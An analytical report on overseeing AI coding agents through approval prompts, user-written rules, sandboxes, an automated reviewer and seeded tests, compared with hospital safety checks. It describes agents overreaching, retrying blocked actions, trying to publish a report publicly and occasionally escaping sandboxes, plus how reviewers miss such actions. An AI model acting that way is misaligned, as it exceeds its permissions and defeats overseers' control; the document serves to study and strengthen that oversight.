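| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | about 40% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because their rules settled so few decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. These 35 people faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

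Choosing "ask" was understandable. A person who doesn't yet know what the agent will try to delete can't easily say "never", and the "never" rules people wrote also blocked 11 necessary actions. But in this script, all the actions that read private information were overreach. A "never" rule for those actions would have blocked nothing necessary, yet only ten of the 35 people chose one.

It's less clear why people who had written rules then approved so much. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. This is partly selection, because the people most opposed to an action had already blocked it with a "never" rule and didn't get a prompt. But selection can't explain the whole result, since the 40% of overreach that rule writers blocked includes what their rules stopped automatically. Perhaps writing the rules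 made people feel that they had already been careful, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. They approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take, so some had changed their minds.

Overreach is also a milder test than danger. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which more than 80% of people in every group approved and many would probably welcome. Excluding that call, approval of the prompts was 32% in the group asked to approve every action, 40% in the group with automated review and 61% in the group with rules, so the gap doesn't depend on the call. Salerno and colleagues say participants in this experiment approved most of the overreach, but only the people with their own rules did.

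Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, then put all later recruits in the rules group to bring it closer in size to the others. Later recruits might have differed from earlier ones, so Yan repeated the analysis with the 94 people who had joined before the change. In that sample, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The estimate is rough (95% interval 10 to 40 points) because only 16 of the 94 were in the rules group, but the late recruits didn't create the gap. The difference between written rules and automated review is less certain, because it lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

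In the experiment, the people who answered the most prompts blocked the most overreach, which is evidence against the simple claim that fewer prompts are better. But 18 prompts in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, and Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 or more. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so user satisfaction wouldn't have shown that some groups blocked less overreach.

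Yan suggests that a product could show users which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them for approval, or propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Narrow rules might be easier to commit to, as long as the product doesn't base them on hurried approvals.

Hospitals mostly don't leave this job to the person at the gate. At Partners, a committee decided which drug pairs belonged in which tier, and prescribers had to work with its decisions. A company could likewise write "never" rules for its developers, but someone who uses an agent at home to book travel has no committee to write them.

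### Field evidence and simulations

Tiering is the only one of these designs with evidence from real work that bears on safety. That evidence comes from hospitals and is mixed, with the Dutch trial suggesting a modest benefit. The rejection rate for plans also comes from ordinary use, but it measures how often people disagreed with a plan, not how often they detected problems.

Researchers have tested scheduled checks, consequence displays and user-written rules only in simulated sessions of roughly 11 to 20 minutes. In all of them, people encountered problems far more often than they probably would at work. The agent made a mistake in six of every seven tasks in the experiment on scheduled checks. Half of the requests in the experiment on displays were unsafe, and seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach. People who find problems that often have good reason to keep checking.

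A fuller display is therefore most justified where requests are few and mistakes are permanent. An extra 17 seconds is a reasonable delay before an agent deletes a shared database, even if the benefit is smaller than the experiment suggests. The same delay on every routine command would give users another reason to turn the prompts off.

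## Automated reviewers and sandboxes

Even a clearer approval prompt works only if someone reads it. For a few hazards, hospitals remove this dependence by making the dangerous act physically impossible, and a sandbox does something similar for an AI agent. An automated reviewer still judges each action, but it uses a model, which doesn't get tired as a human reviewer does.

### Removing the hazard from the ward

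Concentrated potassium chloride can stop a patient's heart if a nurse injects it undiluted. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* describes a large Israeli hospital, Assaf Harofeh Medical Center, that used to send the concentrate to every ward in the weekly order. The wards kept it in separate cupboards with a high-alert sticker, and nurses added each dose to an infusion bag. The cupboard and sticker help only if the nurse notices them. If the pharmacy keeps the concentrate and sends the wards diluted bags instead, the nurse has no concentrate to inject by mistake.

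Connectors can work the same way. If the tip of a feeding-tube syringe doesn't fit an IV line, even an exhausted nurse can't connect the two by mistake.

The case for these limits rests more on logic than on evidence. Fatal mix-ups are so rare that a single hospital could remove the concentrate and see no change in its deaths. Some wards also need strong solutions. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* found that a common error in intensive care was giving a solution too strong for a small vein, and that almost a quarter of the reported errors had consequences for the patient. The same solution may be right for a line into a large vein, so the unit has to keep it and rely on people to use it correctly.

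Staff could also work around a physical limit. A ward that runs short at night might borrow concentrate from intensive care, and an adapter can join two connectors designed not to fit together. These examples are guesses based on how nurses dealt with missing linen and unreadable barcodes, not recorded cases.

Unlike an ordinary ward, which can manage without the concentrate, a coding agent can't do much without the commands that cause damage, because developers need it to delete files and run programs. But a company can use a sandbox to limit where those commands take effect.

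### What a sandbox restricts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox for Claude Code that lets commands change files only in the agent's working folder and reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination against an approved list. Both limits are needed because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out a private key, and an agent that could change any file could give itself network access.

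The operating system applies both limits to every program that a command starts. This helps with opaque commands such as `python3 setup.py`. Whatever the file contains, it can't change documents elsewhere on the machine or contact an unapproved server.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. A developer who used to get 200 prompts a day would get 32. A broad allow-rule also removes prompts, but unlike the sandbox, it doesn't limit what the commands can reach. The remaining prompts should also deserve more attention, because they mostly concern actions that cross the sandbox boundary. Nobody has published a catch rate for them, so it isn't clear that users read them more carefully.

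A sandbox can't check whether an action is what the user wanted. It would let an agent delete every file in the working folder. If the developer had approved the connection to the code server, the sandbox would treat deleting a colleague's branch like any other use of that connection. Anthropic has also received a report of data leaving through an address that the sandbox had to allow.

### Why people leave the sandbox

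Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. On Linux, users have to install two packages before the sandbox works, according to Anthropic's documentation. A build may then fail because it needs a file or server that the sandbox blocks. The developer can work out which permission is missing or run the build outside the sandbox, which is quicker. Some users in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned the sandbox off.

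Anthropic has moved parts of its own products outside the boundary for similar reasons. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out. Only the code that the agent executes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved out the local programs that connect Cowork to other tools, because updates kept breaking them and some needed databases on the user's computer. It believes that moving the agent had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code.

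Isolation also hides activity from people with good reason to watch it. Companies' security teams complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, is Claude Code's automated reviewer. Most actions never reach it. File reads and searches pass automatically, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control. The user's own narrow allow-rules still apply.

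Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a model that works in two stages. The first stage is a quick filter that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic uses two stages because reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive.

In the case of the old branches, the deletion command would reach the filter, and the slower check would then compare it with the user's vague request and block it. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

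The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. It removes the tool output because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. The reviewer therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

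This design keeps the examination term in the earlier formula close to 100% for every action that reaches the reviewer, from the first of the day to the five-hundredth. The remaining failures are in recognition and refusal.

### What 52 cases can show

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overreach.

| Reviewer | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed |
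|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check prevented needless blocks on about 810 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. It also let through about five of the 52 overreaching actions that the filter had caught.

A miss rate of 17% means about nine cases, which is too few for a precise estimate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true miss rates that fit the result:

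(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 9/52, *n* is 52, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is about 9% to 30%, so auto mode might miss anywhere from one in 11 overreaching actions to nearly one in three.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic found the 52 cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

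When dangerous actions are rare, even a false-block rate of 0.4% can make most refusals mistaken. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, auto mode would block 83 of them and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five in six refusals would be mistaken. A user who must review those refusals could get used to overturning them, much as prescribers do with alerts.

### Auto mode against manual approval

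In Anthropic's swapped-prompt experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, and adding testers would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. They helped least where auto mode failed, perhaps because those commands looked less dangerous to both.

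The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which may be why auto mode did slightly better in it than on the 52 real cases. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still let 11% through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

The company's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, defined as at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode ones.

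Users chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was risky. In Vorwerck's customer interviews, an engineer at the software company Gusto described using auto mode for most things but checking each action by hand on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when both kinds of review work equally well.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions because blocked attempts also look suspicious, the rate is only 2.4%, even with all 63 harmful sessions included. Anthropic hasn't published the share of sessions it flagged in each mode, which would show whether this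 happened.

Other differences could make the figures understate auto mode's advantage. For example, if its sessions run longer, each one has more chances to go wrong, so the advantage per action would be larger. The grading could favour either side. For example, a grading model that interprets users' requests the way the reviewer does would tend to rate the actions the reviewer allowed as acceptable. The field data are therefore encouraging but don't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

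### An independent test

Anthropic commissioned outside firms to attack auto mode and strengthened it after one found weaknesses. A separate academic evaluation, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It gave three agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and recorded what each product's automated reviewer did.

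Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 inside it. OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than in-scope ones.

These results look much worse than Anthropic's, but the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key allows only the user's own files to be deleted. The agent proposes to delete somebody else's, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

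The researchers then added the missing rule, such as a limit to one person's files for one project, to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the rule | Permitted actions blocked, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20% to 26% | 10%, then 3% |
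| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here, not 54%, because the reviewer didn't always give the same verdict. Over three rounds, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Clear rules helped the agents even more. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the rules included, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users would have to think of them in advance, and most participants in Yan's experiment avoided doing so by choosing "ask".

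### When the agent and the reviewer miss the same thing

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. In the file-deletion example, neither model knew that the user meant only their own files, so the reviewer had no reason to object. A hospital pharmacist who checks a doctor's order has different training and may know something about the patient that the doctor overlooked. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's two models both came from Anthropic and worked from the same request.

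A more capable reviewer doesn't solve this. In Codex and Qwen Code, stronger models missed about as many actions as weaker ones. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests for a slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, compared with 23 for the weaker model.

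More information helps reviewers once the rules are clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in earlier output that Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive. In a version of the test that could run with any model, reviewers that knew the rules missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without that output and 4% with it. Anthropic withholds output from the reviewer to protect it from planted instructions, which reduces its accuracy somewhat. Anthropic has since given the reviewer selected facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

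Another solution is to run the command first and let the reviewer judge what it did. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that copies the state of a sandbox, runs the command inside the sandbox, and lists the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. A model compares that list with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the copy if it refuses.

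Their example is `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and recompiles the program. In one project the command deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen, but the list of deleted files makes it obvious.

In tests on 102 tasks that hid a harmful act inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of matching tasks with harmless tools. Anthropic's auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with other companies' models, so the result doesn't measure the product as sold. Caper can't undo anything outside its sandbox, so it cuts off the network while the command runs. For the branches on the server, it could report that the command tried to connect, but not which branches it would delete.

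Reviewers would still make some errors with full information. When Codex's reviewer had the rules, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, yet it still approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons for approval were mostly that the action was small or reversible.

### How much control users keep

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely inspect or adjust. Codex, for example, let users turn its reviewer on or off for a whole session but not for individual tools.

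According to Anthropic, users can write rules for Claude Code that always block an action or always require a prompt, even in auto mode. A manager at Garner Health set the automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer treats it as a reason to block. But that limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that matters. In most sessions, the only explanation for a refusal is the category of rule that the action broke.

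These controls protect only people who use them, so the default setting matters. By late November 2026, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode by default on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records the same default. Automated scripts still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. People who had chosen another mode keep it. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can now include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so a user who is tired of prompts can leave manual mode from the prompt itself.

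Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That suits someone who wants to leave a task running overnight, but Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent ask when the scope is unclear. A question such as "only your own files?" would have prevented many of the errors in their tests and would be easier to answer than a prompt about a deletion command.

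Users can keep some control by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works only while someone is watching. Much of the remaining checking happens at the end, when colleagues review the finished code. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users among its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests. More productive developers may have adopted auto mode first, but if it causes even part of the increase, it adds to the pull requests that reviewers already approve without comment.

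### Whether a refusal binds the agent

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent not to work around the block. The agent may not follow that instruction, so the main protection is that its next attempt is usually reviewed too. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

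An agent can still try again after a refusal. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because the reviewer will often refuse similar actions for the same reason. To stop repeated attempts, the system brings in the user after three refusals in a row.

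Unattended runs have no user to bring in. In March, Anthropic said auto mode would end any such run that reached the limit. Its current documentation says the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work over a few mistaken refusals, but it leaves the agent free to keep trying.

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach without relying on its cooperation or on a new verdict for each action. If the key to the company's database is outside the boundary, the tenth attempt to read it should fail like the first. Sandboxes have flaws too, and Anthropic reports that its models have occasionally escaped one to finish a task. Still, the company describes auto mode as a layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. Willison also prefers to limit the data and tools that an agent can reach. For unattended work, it seems safer to set the boundary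 first and then use the reviewer to protect what the agent can still damage inside it.

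## Finding workarounds that leave no trace

Even with a sandbox and an automated reviewer, a company needs to know whether people use the remaining gates as intended. The gates' own logs don't show this, because they record a scan of a copied wristband as a normal scan and an approval given without reading the request as a normal approval.

### Logged overrides and observed workarounds

Koppel and colleagues found overrides for 10.3% of drug administrations in the logs of four American hospitals from December 2005. Observers working with van der Veen and colleagues saw workarounds in 62.7% of administrations at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The difference between these figures doesn't show how many workarounds logs miss, because the studies counted different things at different times and places.

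The American figure counts doses that a nurse documented without a confirming scan. It leaves out 1,376 overrides, some because the reason was ambiguous and others because the nurse was filling in the record afterwards, which can itself be a workaround. The Dutch figure counts any departure from the ward's own procedures, so it includes cases where a nurse scans several patients' drugs together without triggering an override.

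Those procedures also differed between hospitals. According to the study's protocol, some hospitals attached short-stay surgical patients' wristbands to the drug cart, so scanning a wristband there followed the rules. At one hospital, a nurse whose patient was asleep was supposed to leave the drug at the bedside and record it as given. Koppel's team would have classed that as documenting a dose too early.

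A hospital can find out how much its log misses only by comparing observations and log entries for the same doses. Suppose an observer watches 100 doses and sees workarounds in 60. The log contains 12 overrides for those 100 doses, and 10 of them are among the 60 with workarounds. The log has then captured a sixth of the workarounds, and its other two overrides weren't workarounds.

Koppel and colleagues also list which methods revealed each workaround. Observation helped reveal 11 of the first 13 on their list. The override logs helped reveal only two: giving a drug without scanning the patient, and giving it without scanning the drug. The logs did not help reveal copied wristbands.

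### Watching people work

Observation requires trained observers and a written procedure to compare with what they see. For the Dutch study, van der Veen and colleagues trained three pharmacy students. Each had to score at least eight out of ten in an exam and then spend a week on practice observations. The researchers planned to introduce them to nurses as monitors of the hospital's drug distribution system. The students accompanied nurses on randomly chosen rounds, wrote down what happened to each dose, and later compared their notes with the prescriptions and the ward's procedures.

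When they planned the study, the researchers assumed that nurses would use workarounds for 8% of doses. The true figure was nearly eight times as high, even though the nurses knew they were being watched. Specialists who had read the earlier research could still badly underestimate how common workarounds were until they observed the nurses directly.

An observer can see a nurse scan a code on a cart, but not whether the nurse has read the label. Observation also works poorly when the procedure doesn't cover a situation. One of the Dutch hospitals had no written instruction for a patient who was asleep or away, so an observer had no rule to apply. Observation takes too much work for a hospital to keep it up on every ward.

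A company could watch developers in a similar way, by sitting beside them or recording their screens with their consent. This would show whether they opened `setup.py` before allowing the agent to run it, or turned on bypass mode when a deadline approached. It would be less informative about short commands, because an observer can't tell whether a user is reading a line of text or staring past it.

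### Impossible and improbable records

An event log lists each activity with its time, the case it belongs to and often the person responsible. Process mining uses software to reconstruct from such a log how people carried out a procedure. In *Business Process Workarounds*, Outmazgin and Soffer tested how well process mining finds workarounds in five purchasing processes at three organisations. Of six kinds of workaround that employees had described in interviews, they found that four left recognisable patterns in the logs.

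The simplest pattern is a missing step, such as a purchase request that someone closed before anyone had approved or declined it. In another, someone changes information after a manager has based a decision on it, and the request never goes back for a new decision. In a third, someone does a colleague's job. At one organisation, an employee gave 102 final approvals without authority. They were scattered across two years, whereas holiday cover would have produced a few short clusters.

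The remaining detectable pattern depends on timing. If employees carry on without waiting for an approval and fill in the record later, the log may show one very long step followed by one or more impossibly short ones. Outmazgin and Soffer flag two consecutive steps, *a* and *b*, when

duration of *a* ≥ upper limit for *a*, and duration of *b* ≤ lower limit for *b*

In their example, a director took more than 15 days to approve a request, and the last two steps then took less than a minute each. Employees had probably gone ahead while they waited. But the record would look the same if the director had been on holiday and a clerk had only two boxes to tick afterwards. The share of purchase requests that matched this pattern ranged from 5.9% at an academic organisation to 68.1% at a company that imports medical equipment. Some of those matches probably don't involve workarounds, since the researchers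 allow an upper limit only slightly above the average duration.

The two kinds of workaround they could not detect in general both produce valid records of something untrue, as the copied wristband does. Some employees split a large purchase into several small ones to stay below the price that triggers extra approvals. Others create a fictitious record, such as a registration for a student who only wants an interview, so the system will let them continue.

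Scan times can still expose careless use of copied wristband barcodes. If a nurse scans codes for six patients in different rooms within 20 seconds, at least some of the codes must be copies. A nurse who scans one copy before visiting each room would leave no such sign.

For *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues watched and interviewed staff at five Dutch healthcare organisations and found 51 workarounds. They then looked for eight of these in the logs of a sixth organisation and found all eight. They had picked workarounds that seemed feasible to detect, so the result doesn't show what share of all workarounds could be found in logs.

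One of the eight concerned vital signs, which nurses were supposed to measure before 9 am and enter into the computer immediately. Many wrote the results on paper and entered them later. In one case, the nurse gave the measurement time as 8:00, but the system logged the entry at 11:04. The method relies on nurses to report the measurement time honestly, because the record would look the same if a nurse measured late and typed an earlier time.

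Another workaround was visible only in the totals. In an emergency, nurses could place a one-time drug order without a doctor, and some did so when there was no emergency. The researchers couldn't tell from a single morphine order whether there had been an emergency, so they compared wards and flagged those where one-time orders made up an unusually large share of the total. A manager can tell from this which wards to visit, but not which orders were improper.

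Log analysis also needs an accurate account of the intended procedure. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a study of a smaller company, found that incomplete descriptions hindered the analysis and that people still had to interpret the results. Van der Waal (2022) also points out that the log doesn't record work done entirely outside the system.

Agent software can keep better logs than a hospital, because it can store the exact command, when the prompt appeared and when the user answered. If a user allows a 40-line script half a second after it first appears, they can't have read it. But a two-minute delay doesn't show that the user read the script, because they may have been doing something else.

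### Mistakes that people undo

Researchers can also look for the consequences of a failed check. In their trial comparing a click with re-entry, Adelman and colleagues relied on a measure called retract-and-reorder, which counts cases in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. The first order was probably for the wrong patient. Hospitals can calculate this measure from their ordering records alone, without anyone having to admit a mistake.

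Researchers telephone the clinicians to check that the pattern means what it seems to mean. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adelman's group now does this for new versions of the measure. A program searches for new cases every 30 minutes, and an interviewer calls within six hours, while the clinician still remembers the order. The interviewer asks open questions about what happened instead of asking the clinician to admit an error. Two other clinicians then judge each case independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

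The result is a positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are errors of the intended kind. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports a value of more than 76.2% for wrong-patient orders. A newer measure looks for orders with the wrong dosing frequency, and interviews confirmed 130 of 151 flagged cases, or 86% (95% interval 80% to 91%). Shortening the measure's time limits, from 30 minutes to five and from ten minutes to two, raised this to 90%, but the measure then found fewer than half as many cases.

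The measure is automatic, so it can be used in studies that would otherwise be too large to run. In one trial of 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders, limiting clinicians to one open patient record did not reduce wrong-patient orders compared with allowing four. National guidance had recommended the limit based on expert opinion.

Positive predictive value doesn't show how many errors the measure misses. The measure can't count errors that reach the patient, as Spector and colleagues acknowledge, and this could mislead a hospital. If a new screen made clinicians less likely to notice their mistakes, they would cancel fewer orders, and the measure would improve while patients received more wrong drugs.

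An equivalent for agents would count actions that a user approves and then quickly reverses, for example by restoring a file or undoing a code change. Researchers would have to validate the measure by asking users why they reversed the action, because many people undo safe changes that they don't like. It would miss mistakes discovered late, such as a deleted branch that a colleague looks for a month later, and actions that nobody can undo. It would also count both honest errors and careless approvals, so it would measure the damage from a weak gate better than it would identify the cause.

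### Auditing permissions

A standing permission doesn't appear in the record of prompts, but it does appear in the user's settings. An auditor needs the users' settings files, the mode of each session, and a count of the actions that ran under each rule. The count matters because an unused rule is harmless in practice, while another may cover thousands of commands a week. With these data, a company can calculate what share of actions reach a gate, which it can't do from the prompts alone.

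An auditor who checks only the settings files could overestimate or underestimate the risk. Broad allow-rules stay in the files while auto mode ignores them, which can make the risk look higher than it is. Anthropic also lets users change modes mid-session with a keyboard shortcut, so a session that began with prompts may have finished without them. Even a complete audit can't show whether users read the prompts that remain.

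Workarounds are harder to find in hospitals. An administrator can list the drugs that an override releases from a cabinet, but a password taped to a monitor doesn't appear in any settings file.

### Warning signs in the pace of approvals

Mitchell and colleagues propose detecting failing oversight from how people behave at the prompt. One warning sign is reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Another is a person disagreeing with the agent less often over time. They also suggest tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires.

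These ideas are reasonable but remain proposals, and each sign has an innocent explanation. People get faster at reviewing a familiar kind of command, and they refuse less often when the agent has learned what they want. A developer who wrote a file doesn't need to open it before approving a change. Researchers can't measure whether an agent's style changes with fatigue because they have no reliable measure of fatigue.

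Refusals are also too rare for a manager to learn much about one person from a single session. At the 3% refusal rate of ordinary Claude Code users, a person who answers 50 prompts would refuse one or two. If each answer is independent, the chance of no refusals is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, even if the person is paying as much attention as before. A manager who investigated every session without refusals would mostly find sessions where this happened by chance. Refusal rates become useful only over many sessions, and even then the manager should compare similar requests, because a day of routine edits will produce fewer refusals than a day of database work.

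Researchers could validate the warning signs by checking whether they predict a failure to catch a dangerous request. Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 testers was suited to this, but its announcement gives no response times. If the testers who approved the swapped command had answered earlier prompts unusually fast, companies would have some reason to trust speed as a warning sign. Without that link, speed would measure impatience rather than the risk of missing a dangerous request.

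### Seeded tests

Seeded tests, like the swapped prompt in Anthropic's experiment, measure the catch rate directly. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. It records whether the screener flags the weapon, then reveals that the weapon was artificial.

A company that swaps the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did, should then reveal the test and show the real request, because the user has not yet approved it. To run such tests, the company needs control over the prompt, a set of believable commands and a record of users' answers.

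The choice of test commands affects the result. If an agent is changing the colour of a button and suddenly asks to erase a database, the mismatch may alert a user who would approve a more plausible deletion. Testing only obvious dangers would also reveal little about how users judge commands such as `python3 setup.py`. The tests should therefore vary in difficulty and arrive at random times. They should also include some unusual but safe requests, since a user who refuses everything unfamiliar would otherwise get a perfect score.

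Asking users why they approved a test command, as Spector's interviewers question clinicians, could help separate those who didn't read it from those who didn't understand it. But seeded tests, like any study of the prompts, don't cover commands that run in bypass mode.

Hospitals can't easily copy this method. A program can swap the text of a prompt without changing what will run, but a hospital that put the wrong tablet in a nurse's tray would have to rely on someone to stop the nurse in time. Airport screening is closer to the agent case, but a screener's whole job is to look for threats, while a developer answers prompts in the middle of other work.

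### How many tests a team needs

The Wilson interval, applied earlier to auto mode's 52 cases of overreach, shows how precisely a set of tests measures the catch rate. For 143 refusals in 1,053 tests, the interval runs from 11.6% to 15.8%. A team that saw three refusals in 20 tests would get a similar rate, 15%, but its interval would run from 5.2% to 36.0%, so the team couldn't tell whether its members catch one danger in 20 or more than one in three.

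The rows for 50 and 200 tests below are invented, with catch rates close to that of Anthropic's testers.

| Tests | Refusals | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 7% to 26% |
| 200 | 28 | 14% | 10% to 19% |
| 1,053 | 143 | 13.6% | 12% to 16% |

Even a perfect score is weak evidence when there are few tests. If a team refuses all 20 dangerous requests, the interval for its catch rate still extends down to 84%, and at that rate the team would let through about one dangerous request in six.

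For planning, a simpler formula gives the approximate number of tests, *n*, needed for a margin of error *m* around an expected catch rate *p*:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

With an expected rate of 14%, a margin of ten percentage points takes about 46 tests and a margin of five takes about 185. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tests needed.

Most companies will want to know whether a change has helped, which takes more tests than a rough estimate does. Suppose a clearer prompt doubles the catch rate from 14% to 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 130 tests with the old prompt and another 130 with the new one. If ten developers each got one test a week, both sets would take six months. A smaller improvement would take longer to detect, so a small team should pool its results with other teams or test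 only for large effects.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but 13 tests of each of ten people are less informative than one test of each of 130 people. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (tests per person − 1) × correlation between one person's answers

With 13 tests per person and a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 4.6. The 130 tests would then be worth about 28 independent ones for estimating how developers in general behave. Repeated tests are still useful for measuring how much individuals differ.

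An employer can learn very little about one person from a single missed test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining. But 86% of Anthropic's testers missed theirs, so a rule that sent everyone who missed a test on a break would apply to most of them, including people who weren't tired.

### Whether testing makes people more careful

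Seeded tests measure vigilance and might also improve it, because they make dangerous-looking requests more common. People in the visual-search experiment missed far fewer tools when half of the images contained one. But if one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and a company adds one test per 100 requests, only about 1.1% of requests will look dangerous. At 60 requests an hour, a user would already see a test every 100 minutes. To reach 50%, the company would have to add about one test for every real request, and users would turn off the prompts.

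People may also take more care because they know a test could come at any time. This would be a real benefit, and the measured catch rate would be accurate as long as the tests continued and users couldn't recognise them. But the rate would overstate how careful users were before the testing started, or how careful they would be after it ended.

Tests could also make people less careful. A user who has learned that alarming prompts are usually tests may approve a real one, assuming nothing will happen. Others may learn to recognise the company's usual test commands and refuse only those.

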